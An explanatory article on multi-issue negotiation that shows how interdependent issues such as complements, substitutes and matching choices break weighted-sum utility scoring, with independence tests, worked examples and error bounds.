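# Interdependent issues in negotiation: why complementarities break weighted-sum scoring, and how to find a deal anyway

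## Deals with several issues and the weighted-sum score

In a multi-issue negotiation, two or more parties try to settle several matters in a single agreement, such as the salary, holidays and insurance in an employment contract. The issues are interdependent when the value of a choice on one depends on what the parties choose on another. For example, a machine may be worth little to a factory whose staff cannot run it, but much more if the seller also trains them. Negotiators, and the software that advises or replaces them, usually score possible agreements by giving each issue a weight, scoring the outcome on each issue, and adding up the weighted scores. This method ignores interdependence. Researchers in decision theory, game theory and automated negotiation (in which computer programs bargain with one another or on behalf of people) study when the method works and what to do when it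 does not.

### Issues, options and deals

An issue is one matter the parties have to settle, an option is one way of settling it, and a deal names one option for every issue. In the talks that created the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute founded in 1972 to ease Cold War tensions, one issue was what form the institute would take. Raiffa recalls in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that the two options were a central facility with its own researchers and a loose federation.

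The number of possible deals is the product of the number of options for each issue. In the experiment in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate in groups over five issues with four options each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals.

To compare deals, a party needs a utility, which gives each deal a number, higher for deals the party prefers. It also needs to know its best option if the talks fail, called its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining exercises for people and language models, defines a party's surplus as the utility of a deal minus the value of the party's BATNA. This sets the value of a reference deal, the point from which the party measures its gains, to zero. The reference deal is usually no agreement or the status quo.

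A party's reservation value is the lowest utility it should accept. If the party measures utility as its gain over no agreement, the reservation value is zero. On any other scale, the party has to work it out. Howard Raiffa judged in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) that negotiators usually do this very poorly.

### Scoring a job offer

The weighted-sum score, also called linear additive utility, computes the utility of a deal x from the options x₁, …, xₙ that it names on the n issues:

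u(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

Here v₁(x₁) is the party's score for the option chosen on issue 1, and w₁ is that issue's weight. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) sets out the common version, in which the scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so every deal gets a utility between 0 and 1.

Negotiators often multiply everything by 100 and call the results points. Wachowicz's *Negotiation and Arbitration Support with Analytic Hierarchical Process* gives the example of an employee who divides 100 points among three issues: 50 for salary, 30 for holiday and 20 for life insurance. On each issue, the worst option gets no points, the best gets all of that issue's points, and the others get something in between. The employee's column below comes from Wachowicz, and the employer's is invented to supply the other side of the negotiation.

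| Issue | Option | Employee's points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 3,000 PLN | 0 | 30 |
| | 4,000 PLN | 15 | 20 |
| | 5,000 PLN | 40 | 10 |
| | 6,000 PLN | 50 | 0 |
| Holiday | 20 days | 0 | 20 |
| | 25 days | 10 | 10 |
| | 30 days | 30 | 0 |
| Life insurance | employee pays | 0 | 50 |
| | employer pays | 20 | 0 |

One offer has a salary of 4,000 PLN, 25 days of holiday and insurance at the employee's expense. Salary has a weight of 0.5 and this option scores 0.3, holiday has a weight of 0.3 and this option scores one third, and the insurance option scores zero. The offer's utility is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.25, or 25 points. A second offer has the same holiday and a salary of only 3,000 PLN, but the employer pays for the insurance. It scores 0 + 10 + 20 = 30 points, so the employee should prefer it despite the lower pay.

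If the employee also has an offer from another firm, worth 28 points on this scale, then 28 is the reservation value. The first offer is 3 points worse than walking away, and the second is 2 points better. Subtracting 28 from every total would make the rival offer the reference deal, with value zero, without changing the ranking of the deals.

Salary's weight of 50 points measures the step from the worst salary on the list to the best, so it depends on which salaries are listed. If the parties struck out 3,000 PLN, the step from the new minimum of 4,000 PLN to 6,000 PLN would be worth only 35 points, and salary's weight relative to the other issues would have to fall accordingly.

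### What the formula makes easy

With a weighted sum, a party can find its best deal one issue at a time. The employee picks the option with the highest score for salary, then for holiday, then for insurance. This means checking 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 scores instead of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 deals. The difference grows quickly with the number of issues, because each new issue adds only one weight and one short list of scores but multiplies the number of deals.

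One party's instructions in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* show how much a negotiator can learn from such lists. The party can get at most 10, 26, 10, 44 and 10 points from the five issues, and it must reach 62. The options on the fourth issue are worth 3, 0, 44 and 27. If the party accepts the option worth 3, it can get at most 59 points, even with its best option on every other issue. It can therefore refuse any deal that includes the option worth 3 or the one worth 0, which rules out half of the 1,024 deals without checking their other terms.

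The same property lets a party put a price on a concession. Wachowicz's employee loses 10 points if the salary drops from 6,000 to 5,000 PLN and can ask for five more days of holiday, from 20 to 25, as exact compensation. Against another party with different priorities, such exchanges can do better than break even. Suppose the two sides in the job talks are close to agreeing on 4,000 PLN, 25 days and insurance at the employer's expense, a deal worth 45 points to the employee and 30 to the employer. The employee now offers to pay for the insurance in return for a salary of 5,000 PLN:

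- The employee gives up 20 points on insurance and gains 25 on salary, for a total of 50.
- The employer gives up 10 points on salary and gains 50 on insurance, for a total of 70.

Both are better off, because each conceded on the issue that mattered less to it. Negotiators call this trading across issues, or logrolling. It depends on the parties valuing the issues differently, which Raiffa identifies as the main source of joint gains in the *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003). If the employer had scored the two changes just as the employee did, with the signs reversed, the swap would have left the employer 5 points worse off, and there would have been no bargain.

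### Pareto efficiency and joint value

The first of those two job deals was wasteful, since another deal improved on it for both sides. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal makes one party better off without making another worse off. The deal worth 50 and 70 points is Pareto-efficient, because none of the 24 deals gives either side more without giving the other less. The deal with 30 days of holiday instead of 25, worth 70 points to the employee and 60 to the employer, is also efficient. Even the deal in which the employer gets its way on everything and the employee gets zero points is efficient, because Pareto efficiency rules out waste but not an unequal division.

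There is no fixed rate for converting one party's points into the other's, so adding them does not give a reliable measure of how good a deal is for both together. Doubling all the employer's points would leave the employer's preferences unchanged, but it could change which deal has the largest total.

Money removes this difficulty by giving the parties' utilities a common unit. Joint value is then the sum of those utilities, with gains measured from the reference deal. If a package sells at price p, a buyer who values it at b gains b − p, and a seller whose cost is c gains p − c. The price cancels in the sum, so the joint value is b − c. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, Robu and Klein (2025) use this measure to identify the efficient packages.

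This works because the price can divide any improvement between the parties. Suppose a package is worth 9 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. At a price of 7, each gains 2. A larger package is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 6. At a price of 9, each gains 3, so both prefer the larger package. As long as the parties can set the price freely, they can replace any package that has less than the highest possible joint value with one they both prefer.

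People often stop short of that maximum. In one of Zhu and colleagues' exercises, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several issues at the end of business-school negotiation courses. On average, the pairs reached 87% of the highest joint value available.

When every party's utility is a weighted sum measured in money, joint value is also a sum over the issues, so the parties can maximize it by choosing the option with the largest combined value on each issue. If two parties' points have no common unit, they can multiply one side's points by any positive number, add the other side's, and choose the option with the largest total on each issue. The resulting deal is Pareto-efficient, because any deal that was better for one side and no worse for the other would have a larger total. Different multipliers can lead to different efficient deals, some better for one side and some better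 for the other.

### How the scoring came into practice, and what it takes for granted

Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, did much to bring this kind of scoring into negotiation. His 1982 book set out to explain the "science" of negotiation, in largely nonmathematical language, to practitioners who already knew the art of persuasion. The later supplement describes a routine in three phases. Each party first thinks through its interests and alternatives alone. The parties then meet and draw up a template, which lists the issues and the possible resolutions of each. Finally, each party privately scores the template and sets its reservation value. Wachowicz names two online negotiation systems, Inspire and Negoisst, that also use additive scoring.

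The formula is right only under one condition: a change on one issue must be worth the same whatever the parties agree on the others. The algebra makes this plain. If the parties change issue 1 from x₁ to y₁ and leave the rest alone, the utility changes by

w₁·(v₁(y₁) − v₁(x₁))

and no other issue appears in the expression. Issues that meet the condition are independent. Wachowicz's employee, for instance, has to find the step from 25 to 30 days of holiday worth 20 points at every salary. That is plausible for small differences in pay and less so for someone who could not afford to go anywhere on 3,000 PLN. A weighted sum can accommodate any strength of feeling about an issue, and within an issue the scores may rise as unevenly as they like. What it cannot accommodate is a score for one issue that moves with the outcome on another.

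The condition fails in ordinary negotiations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models for multi-turn conversations, includes a job-offer scenario that covers salary, weekly days off, workplace, company and position. In this scenario, the value of a position depends on the company. If a worker prefers management to engineering at one firm and the reverse at another, no single list of scores for "position" can be correct.

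Raiffa knew this. His 1982 book describes complicated conflicts as having "several interacting issues", and the chapter on scoring in *Negotiation Analysis* has a heading on whether an additive system is appropriate. Even so, most utility models in research on automated negotiation are weighted sums, according to Robu and Klein. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) states that assuming additivity makes computation easier but almost always reduces what the utility function can express.

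It may also make the test problems too easy. MiCRO, a negotiating program introduced in 2022, sorts all deals from best to worst for itself and moves one step down its list each time the opponent makes a new offer. It learns nothing about the opponent, yet it performed as well as or better than most of the leading programs and came second of 15 in a 2023 competition. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that its designers took this as a sign that the usual competition problems might be too simple to reveal differences between sophisticated strategies.

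### Three small examples

Three invented cases show how issues can depend on each other. Values are in units of money, and buying nothing is the reference deal.

In the first, a factory negotiates with a supplier over two yes-or-no issues: whether to buy a machine and whether to buy training for the staff who would run it.

| Machine and training | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
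| Machine only | 2 | 3 |
| Training only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 10 | 6 |

In the second, a company wants to protect its data and is considering two backup services, either of which would do the job.

| Two backups | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First service only | 6 | 3 |
| Second service only | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 6 |

The third adapts an illustration from *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), in which the value of a couch depends on whether it goes with the chair. A buyer is furnishing a room with one couch and one chair, each of which comes in a modern or a classic style. The entries show how much each pair is worth to the buyer.

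| Couch and chair | Modern chair | Classic chair |
|---|---|---|
| Modern couch | 10 | 2 |
| Classic couch | 2 | 10 |

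## Checking whether the issues are independent

Each party has to check its own utility, because two issues can be independent for one side and interdependent for the other. In the machine-and-training example, the seller's costs are additive but the buyer's values are not. The checks below run from easiest to hardest, and a party that finds dependence early can skip the remaining checks for that pair of issues.

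### Does the ranking of options change?

One issue is preferentially independent of another if the party ranks the options on the first in the same order whatever the parties agree on the second. The couch and chair fail this check because the buyer prefers the modern couch with a modern chair but the classic couch with a classic chair. A single reversal of this kind rules out a weighted sum. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives another example, a diner who prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak.

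The other two examples pass this test. The buyer prefers having the machine to not having it, both with training (10 against 2) and without (2 against 0). The company likewise prefers having each backup service to not having it, whether or not it already has the other. The issues in both examples are still interdependent, so a constant ranking is necessary for a weighted sum but not sufficient.

### Does the size of a gain change?

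The next step is to compare amounts. For two yes-or-no issues, the interaction is

value of both − value of the first alone − value of the second alone + value of neither

For the machine and training this is 10 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 6, so they are complements. For the backups it is 7 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −5, so they are substitutes. If the issues are independent, the result is zero.

A buyer can get the same number by comparing two prices: the most it would pay for the machine without training, and the most it would pay to add the machine to a deal that already includes training. These are 2 and 8, so the interaction is 6. This assumes that spending money does not change what the items are worth to the buyer, which may be false for a firm that is short of cash.

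The sign of an interaction is meaningful only if the options on both issues have a natural order, such as no to yes or less to more. For the couch and chair, the calculation gives 10 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 16 if modern comes first on both lists, but −16 if the chairs are listed in the opposite order. The issues are interdependent either way, but "complements" is a poor description because the value depends on whether the two pieces match.

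With more than two options per issue, the party picks a reference option on each issue and calculates the interaction for every combination of the remaining options. Four salaries and three holiday lengths require 3 × 2 = 6 calculations. The party can also check for interactions with a graph. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, draw one curve for each option on the second issue, showing how utility changes with the first. The utility is additive exactly when each curve is a copy of the others, shifted up or down. If five more days of holiday were worth 5 points at the lowest salary and 20 at the highest, the curves would spread apart.

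### The lottery test

Two issues are additively independent if a party's preference between gambles depends only on the probability of each option on each issue, not on which options occur together. To test this for two items, the party compares two coin tosses. One gives either both items or neither, and the other gives either the first item alone or the second alone. Each item has a 50% chance in both tosses, so the party will be indifferent between the tosses if the items are additively independent.

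With the machine-and-training values, the coin toss between both and neither is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average, and the toss between the single items is worth (2 + 2)/2 = 2. The gap of 3 is half the interaction, and this relation holds for any values. For the couch and chair, the first toss is between the two matched pairs and the second is between the two mixed pairs.

| Example | Interaction | Both or neither | One or the other |
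|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and training | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Two backups | −5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Couch and chair | 16 | 10 | 2 |

These figures assume that the person judges a toss by its average value in money. People who dislike risk may fail the test even when the money values add up. If two items are worth 5 each and 10 together, the toss between both and neither yields 10 or 0, while the toss between one item and the other yields 5 either way. A cautious person will choose the second. Fishburn gives an example with two years of income. One gamble pays either $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both, and the other pays $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with the coin deciding the order. He suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble, although the dollars add up in the same way. The lottery test is the right one when the results of a deal are uncertain and the party's attitude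 to risk should count. For deals with known results that the party can price, the interaction in money is the better guide.

Each comparison covers only two options per issue. For issues such as salary and delivery time, Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend choosing three or four evenly spaced levels of each and repeating the comparison across the combinations.

### What the theorems guarantee

A failed check shows that a weighted sum is wrong. Decision theorists have also proved representation theorems, which give conditions that guarantee there are scores that add up to a correct utility. The central condition is that if two deals have the same option on some issue, switching both to another option on that issue never reverses the party's ranking of them.

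The economist Gérard Debreu published the main results in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). The version that Fishburn sets out assumes that the options on each issue vary continuously, as prices and quantities do, that every combination is possible, and that the party's ranking is consistent and has no sudden jumps. Under these assumptions, the rule about shared options guarantees additive scores if at least three issues matter to the party, but not if only two do.

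With two issues, the rule only repeats the first check. Two deals that share an option on one issue differ only on the other, so the rule requires the order of the options to stay the same but lets the size of the steps between them change. With three issues, two deals can share an option and still differ on the other two, so the rule also covers trade-offs. Suppose price is a third issue in the machine-and-training example. Without training, buying the machine for 5 leaves the buyer 3 worse off than buying nothing. With training included in both deals at no extra charge, buying the machine for 5 gives the buyer 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 2 for the training alone. The ranking reverses. Because price in effect measures the gain from the machine, the rule detects a dependence that the first check missed.

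Two issues on their own need an additional requirement, the Thomsen condition. Let a, b and c be options on the first issue and p, q and r options on the second:

if (a, r) is as good as (b, q), and (b, p) is as good as (c, r), then (a, p) must be as good as (c, q)

Additive scores always satisfy this. Writing each "as good as" as an equation between sums, adding the two equations and cancelling the scores for b and r leaves the conclusion. Fishburn gives a utility that violates it, xy + xʸ, where x is 1, 2 or 3 and y is 1, 3 or 5:

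| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The values rise along every row and down every column, so they pass the first check. But (2, 1) ties with (1, 3), and (1, 5) ties with (3, 1). If the scores were additive, (2, 5) would then have to tie with (3, 3), but those deals are worth 42 and 36. So no weighted sum can reproduce even the ranking of these nine deals.

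These guarantees do not cover short lists of options, which negotiators often work with. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows, through proofs and counterexamples, that the rule about shared options is enough only if at least three issues are finely adjustable. With the Thomsen condition, two are enough. For finite lists, Fishburn proves that additive scores exist exactly when no set of the party's comparisons leads to a contradiction after adding and cancelling, as in the table above. No fixed set size is large enough to check for every problem. In practice, he suggests either searching deliberately for contradictions or writing each stated preference as an inequality between sums of unknown scores and looking for scores that satisfy them all. A computer can do the second quickly. If no such scores exist, the issues are interdependent. If some do,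 the answers so far are consistent with a weighted sum, though the next answer may not be.

A result by the economist W. M. Gorman reduces the number of independence conditions to check. If a party's ranking of the combinations on issues A and B does not depend on the remaining issues, and the same is true of B and C, then under Gorman's conditions it is also true of A, B and C together, of A and C, and of each issue alone. Twenty issues have over a million possible groups, but checking a chain of 19 overlapping pairs is enough to cover them all. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples for cases where the independence is not strict, for instance because a preference within a group can become indifference when other issues change. Each of the 19 conditions also has to hold for every way of settling the other 18 issues, so a party cannot verify them with 19 questions.

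Fishburn gives a different condition for gambles, assuming that the party maximizes expected utility and that all combinations of options are possible. The utility is then additive exactly when the party is indifferent between any two 50–50 gambles in which each option on each issue is as likely in one gamble as in the other. This condition applies to two or more issues and does not require continuous options.

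Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa start from a weaker condition, mutual utility independence. It means that a party's preferences between gambles on some of the issues do not depend on how the others are settled, as long as those are certain. To check it for salary, an employee could name the certain salary that is as good as a coin toss between the lowest and highest, once for each holiday length. The answers should agree, apart from small errors. For two issues, with all utilities running from 0 to 1, the condition leads to

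u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the utilities of having the best option on only one issue. The constant k is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero for a weighted sum. For the machine and training, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.2 and k is 15.

Under this condition, one lottery comparison in which both issues matter settles whether k is zero, and it doesn't need to be repeated at other levels. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that two judgments about trade-offs, without a lottery, are enough to decide between the additive and multiplicative forms for any number of issues. These judgments may be easier for people who find gambles hard to judge.

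### Products and logarithms

A sum of separate scores can rank deals correctly even when the issues interact. Suppose a client hires a consultant for x days a week over y weeks and values each day's work at 1, so the contract is worth x·y. The gain from an extra day a week depends on the number of weeks, so the issues interact. But log(x·y) = log x + log y, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. Adding the two logarithms therefore ranks the contracts correctly, provided x and y are above zero.

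| Contract | Value | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days, 10 weeks | 20 | 4.32 |
| 4 days, 10 weeks | 40 | 5.32 |
| 2 days, 20 weeks | 40 | 5.32 |
| 4 days, 20 weeks | 80 | 6.32 |

The interaction between days per week and contract length is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 when calculated from the values, and zero when calculated from their logarithms. But the logarithmic score fails once the deal includes money. Suppose the consultant asks for an extra 30 to work four days a week instead of two. The client should agree for a 20-week contract, where the extra days add 40 in value, and refuse for a 10-week one, where they add 20. The extra days add 1 point to the base-2 logarithmic score in both cases, so no exchange rate between points and money would make both decisions correct.

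The logarithmic score also fails for gambles. A coin toss between the smallest and largest contracts is worth 50 on average, more than a certain 40, but the score treats them as equal. The additive scores in Debreu's theorems have the same limitation, because they reproduce a ranking of deals and not necessarily their value in money. Even the machine-and-training packages can be ranked additively if price is left out, since one point per item puts all four in the right order.

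### What looks like interaction but is not

Sometimes the parties cannot combine two options. Suppose the employer's budget rules out a salary of 6,000 PLN together with 30 days of holiday. The employee's scores do not change, since the combination would still be worth 50 + 30 = 80 points if it were available. The employee should keep the scores and remove the impossible deals from the list.

Missing combinations can, however, hide a real interaction. In this invented price list, each machine is available with only two of three maintenance plans, and the entries show the value of each package to the buyer:

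| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 5 | 3 | unavailable |
| Machine B | unavailable | 5 | 3 |
| Machine C | 3 | unavailable | 5 |

An interaction calculation needs two machines that are both available with the same two plans, and there are none. But the three packages worth 5 include each machine and each plan once, and so do the three worth 3. Additive scores would give both sets the same total. The totals are 15 and 9, so additive scores cannot fit these values. Fishburn uses a similar six-package pattern to show that his 50–50 gambles are too weak a test when some combinations are missing. In *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, Wakker (1993) thinks earlier work underestimated such difficulties. One way around them is to ask about combinations that are not on offer, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out people can often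 imagine and judge.

Correlation can also be mistaken for interdependence. A firm's records may show that every contract with a high salary also had a long holiday, but the employer may simply offer both to senior staff. The pattern doesn't show that either is worth more because of the other. The lottery test separates the two ideas by changing whether the items come together while keeping the chance of each the same. One coin toss gives both items or neither, and the other gives exactly one. If one item is worth 4, the other 3 and both together 7, each toss is worth 3.5 on average, because correlation makes no difference to a party whose utility is additive.

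Finally, the utility of one issue can depend on another without any interaction in the total. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, study two software agents that divide several "pies", one for each issue. They call issues interdependent if an agent's utility from one depends on how the others are settled. To model this, Fatima and colleagues give an agent with a share x_c of issue c the following utility from that issue:

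u_c = K_c·x_c + Σ_j χ_j·(x_c − x_j)

K_c is a positive constant, and each χ_j is a constant that may be positive or negative. The sum runs over all m issues, so the utility from one issue does depend on the shares of the others. But an agent chooses between deals by their total utility. Adding up over the issues, each x_c appears m times with the factor −χ_c and once with every χ_j, which gives

U = Σ_c (K_c + Σ_j χ_j − m·χ_c)·x_c

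This is a weighted sum. With two issues, K₁ = 3, K₂ = 2, χ₁ = 1 and χ₂ = 0, the issues give utilities of 3x₁ and 3x₂ − x₁. The second utility depends on x₁, but the total is 2x₁ + 3x₂, so a larger share of the first issue adds the same amount whatever the share of the second. The issues are therefore independent in the sense that matters for scoring deals.

Fatima and colleagues describe the total as linear, with coefficients of either sign, and say they chose this form to keep the computation manageable. The linear form is also why their results for independent issues carry over to interdependent ones. Their finding that bundling all the issues produces a Pareto-efficient outcome is therefore weak evidence about complements and substitutes. They note that with nonlinear utilities, agents would have to approximate the trade-offs, and the outcome might not be efficient.

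### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Twenty issues form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each issue is yes-or-no, checking every pair requires values for 211 deals: the reference deal, 20 that change one issue from it, and 190 that change two. With four options per issue, each pair needs nine interaction calculations, or 1,710 in all. Few people will answer that many questions carefully.

Checking every pair of issues can still miss interactions among three or more. Suppose a machine, training and a new power line are worth 9 together, but any one or two of them are worth nothing. Starting from no purchase, every pair has an interaction of zero. If the deal already includes the power line, the interaction between the machine and training is 9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 9. With 20 issues, checking every group of three would add 1,140 cases, so it is more practical to repeat the important pair checks from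 a second starting point, such as the current draft agreement.

The best guide to which pairs deserve a question is how the items will be used:

- Does one item need the other in order to work, as a machine needs trained staff?
- Do both items do the same job, like the two backup services?
- Do the choices have to match in style, technical standard or date?
- Do both draw on the same budget, staff or production line?

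The value of each item on its own is a poor guide to which items depend on each other. The machine and training are worth only 2 each, so a party that asked only about its most valuable single items would miss them.

Asking about groups of issues can save more work. Suppose one buyer is negotiating over the machine, training and both backup services, which are worth 2, 2, 6 and 6 separately and 17 together. Grouped by use, the machine and training are worth 10, which is 6 more than their separate values, and the backups are worth 7, which is 5 less. These interactions nearly cancel, so comparing 17 with the sum of the single values, 16, would hide them. The two group values add up to exactly 17, and this one comparison replaces four pair checks between the groups. With 20 issues in five groups of four, the party needs 30 pair checks within groups and 10 comparisons between groups, instead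 of 190 pair checks. Effects can cancel between groups too, so the party should still ask directly about any pair it has a practical reason to suspect.

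## How complementarity breaks a weighted sum

An interaction can cause anything from a small error in a total to the loss of the best deal available. In the couch-and-chair example, a weighted sum cannot rank the deals correctly. In the other two examples, it can rank the packages by their worth to the buyer, but it goes wrong once the parties take the seller's costs into account.

### The couch and the chair

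Suppose the buyer gives the modern couch a score of M, the classic couch C, the modern chair m and the classic chair c, with any weights already included. The scores of the four deals then give these totals:

- the two matched pairs: (M + m) + (C + c)
- the two mixed pairs: (M + c) + (C + m)

Both totals contain the same four numbers, so they are always equal. The true totals are 10 + 10 = 20 for the matched pairs and 2 + 2 = 4 for the mixed ones. No weights or scores can rank the pairs correctly, because each matched pair would have to score above each mixed pair, which would make the matched total larger.

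Asking the buyer more careful questions does not help. If the buyer says that modern couches and classic chairs are slightly nicer, a modern couch with a classic chair, worth 2, scores higher than a matching pair worth 10. If the buyer has no preference on either issue, all four deals get the same score.

Some decision analysts would change the list of issues and keep the formula. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, notes that pairs of shoes may contribute separately to the value of a wardrobe, though left shoes and right shoes do not. The furniture buyer's second issue can likewise become whether the chair matches the couch. A match then adds 8 for either style of couch, so a weighted sum is exact.

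In a negotiation, however, the other side's utility also has to be additive over the new issues. Suppose a classic chair costs the seller 1 more than a modern one. The seller's costs are additive over the original issues, but under the new ones, a match costs the seller 1 more than a mismatch if the couch is classic and 1 less if it is modern. Redefining the issues has moved the interaction from the buyer's utility to the seller's.

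### The machine and the training

The machine and the training are worth 2 each to the buyer separately but 10 together, and the package costs the seller 6. Any price between 6 and 10 would leave both better off, with a joint gain of 10 − 6 = 4. But adding the separate values gives only 4 for the package, so parties who rely on this sum will conclude that no price suits them both and will give up the deal.

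The buyer could instead score the complete package at 100 points, worth 10 in money, and give each item 50 of those points. This values the package correctly but overvalues each item alone, at 5 instead of 2. A buyer who trusted the points would pay 4 for the training alone and lose 2.

A third method minimizes the additive score's largest error. The resulting score is −1.5 plus 5 for each item. The table compares the three methods.

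| Method | Worth: neither | Worth: one item | Worth: both | Joint value: neither | Joint value: one item | Joint value: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Single values added | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Points split evenly | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Smallest worst error | −1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The last two methods pick the right package, but they rank selling one item above no deal, even though selling one item loses 1. Every additive score that picks the package has this fault. To rank both items above the training alone, the score must give the machine a positive value net of its cost. Because the score is additive, it gives the machine the same value when sold alone. This does no harm if the parties sign the whole package at once, but it does if they agree on the machine first and the training then falls through.

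### The smallest possible error

For two yes-or-no issues, the worst error of an additive score is always at least a quarter of the interaction. To see why, let e be the true value of a deal minus its score, and let I be the interaction of the true values. The scores have an interaction of zero, so the errors must account for all of I:

e(both) − e(first only) − e(second only) + e(neither) = I

If no error is larger than E in size, the left-hand side cannot be larger than 4E. So E is at least |I|/4.

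A score reaches this limit only if all four errors are exactly I/4 in size and none of them cancel. For complements, the score must be too low by I/4 for both items and for neither, and too high by I/4 for each item alone. Shifting the true values by these amounts removes the whole interaction, so the resulting score is additive, and it is the only additive score that reaches the limit. With an interaction of 6, the error is 1.5 on every deal, as in the last row of the table. For the couch and chair, the best additive score values all four pairs at 6, and the error is 16/4 = 4.

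The same score also has the smallest total squared error over the four deals. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, give the general result for any number of yes-or-no issues. In the additive score with the smallest squared error, an issue's points equal the average amount it adds over all the ways of settling the other issues. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf power index and use it to measure how much a player contributes to coalitions. Training adds 2 without the machine and 8 with it, so its average is 5.

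With more issues, the quarter rule still gives a minimum. If four deals differ only in how they settle two yes-or-no issues, the worst error is at least a quarter of the interaction between those issues, and it may be larger. For example, the machine, training and power line are worth 9 only as a complete set. The largest interaction between two of these items is 9, so the worst error is at least 2.25, but the smallest worst error any additive score can have is 3. The additive score with the smallest squared error is further off on the complete package, the deal that matters most, which it values at 4.5, half its true worth.

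### The two backups

With substitutes, adding the single values overstates the package's value. Each backup service is worth 6 alone, so the sum for both is 12 and the predicted joint value is 12 − 6 = 6. Together they are actually worth 7, so the joint value is only 1, compared with 6 − 3 = 3 for one service alone. A company that relies on the sum and buys both gives up two thirds of the available joint gain. If it pays 10 for them, the score shows a gain of 2, but the company actually loses 3. The sum of 12 is still useful as an upper limit on the package's value, but it is a poor estimate.

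Changing the weights does not solve this either. If an additive score shows a gain from buying each service alone, it must show a larger gain from buying both, so it cannot represent "buy either, but not both". The company could underrate the second service so that buying only the first scores highest. That gives the right deal until the first service becomes unavailable. Buying nothing would then score higher than buying the second service, even though the second service would now have a joint value of 3.

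One negotiation can contain both kinds of error. In a four-item example from Robu and Klein, each item costs the seller 2. The first two items are worth 7 and 5 to the buyer separately, but only 7 together. The third and fourth are worth nothing separately, but together they add 8 to a package that contains the second. A buyer who adds single values will choose the first two items and expect a joint value of 12 − 4 = 8, but the actual joint value is 7 − 4 = 3. The second, third and fourth items together would have given 13 − 6 = 7, but the buyer rules out the third and fourth because each seems to cost 2 and add nothing.

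### A weight that depends on another issue

A weight is supposed to measure how much an issue matters. Training is worth 2 to the buyer if the deal does not include the machine and 8 if it does. Suppose the seller offers to take the training out of a draft deal and cut the price by 4. The buyer should accept if the draft has no machine, for a gain of 2, and refuse if it has one, because accepting would mean a loss of 4. A buyer who uses a fixed weight gives the same answer in both cases, accepting if the weight is below 4 and refusing if it is above 4.

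An average weight depends on how likely the machine is. Marichal and Mathonet also study a version of the fit in which likelier deals count for more and each issue is settled independently of the others. If the machine has a probability p of being in the deal, the best weight for training is

2·(1 − p) + 8·p = 2 + 6p

The right weight for training is 2.6 when the machine has a 10% chance of being agreed, 5 at 50% and 7.4 at 90%. It rises as agreement on the machine becomes more likely, even though the buyer's preferences have not changed. For the backups, the first service's weight falls from 6 to 1 as agreement on the second becomes certain.

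### When a weighted sum is good enough

A small interaction causes only small errors. With two yes-or-no issues, the best additive score misvalues each deal by a quarter of the interaction, so it can misjudge the difference between two deals by at most half the interaction. If their scores differ by more than that, it ranks them correctly. With an interaction of 0.4, for example, it can misrank only deals whose scores are within 0.2 of each other.

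Interactions also shrink when the talks cover only a narrow range. The consultant's contract, whose value is days per week multiplied by weeks, had an interaction of 20 over the ranges of 2 to 4 days and 10 to 20 weeks. If the parties have narrowed the talks to between 3 and 3.5 days and between 14 and 16 weeks, the four corner contracts are worth 42, 49, 48 and 56. The interaction is now 56 − 49 − 48 + 42 = 1, and an additive score fitted to those four contracts is wrong by only 0.25 on each. The client needs to fit the score to that range, and refit it if the talks move outside it.

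If the parties have already settled one of two linked issues, the link no longer causes a scoring error, provided the buyer updates the weight on the other issue. Once the machine is certain to be part of the deal, training is worth 8, and the buyer can replace the old weight with that value and add it to the scores for any independent issues.

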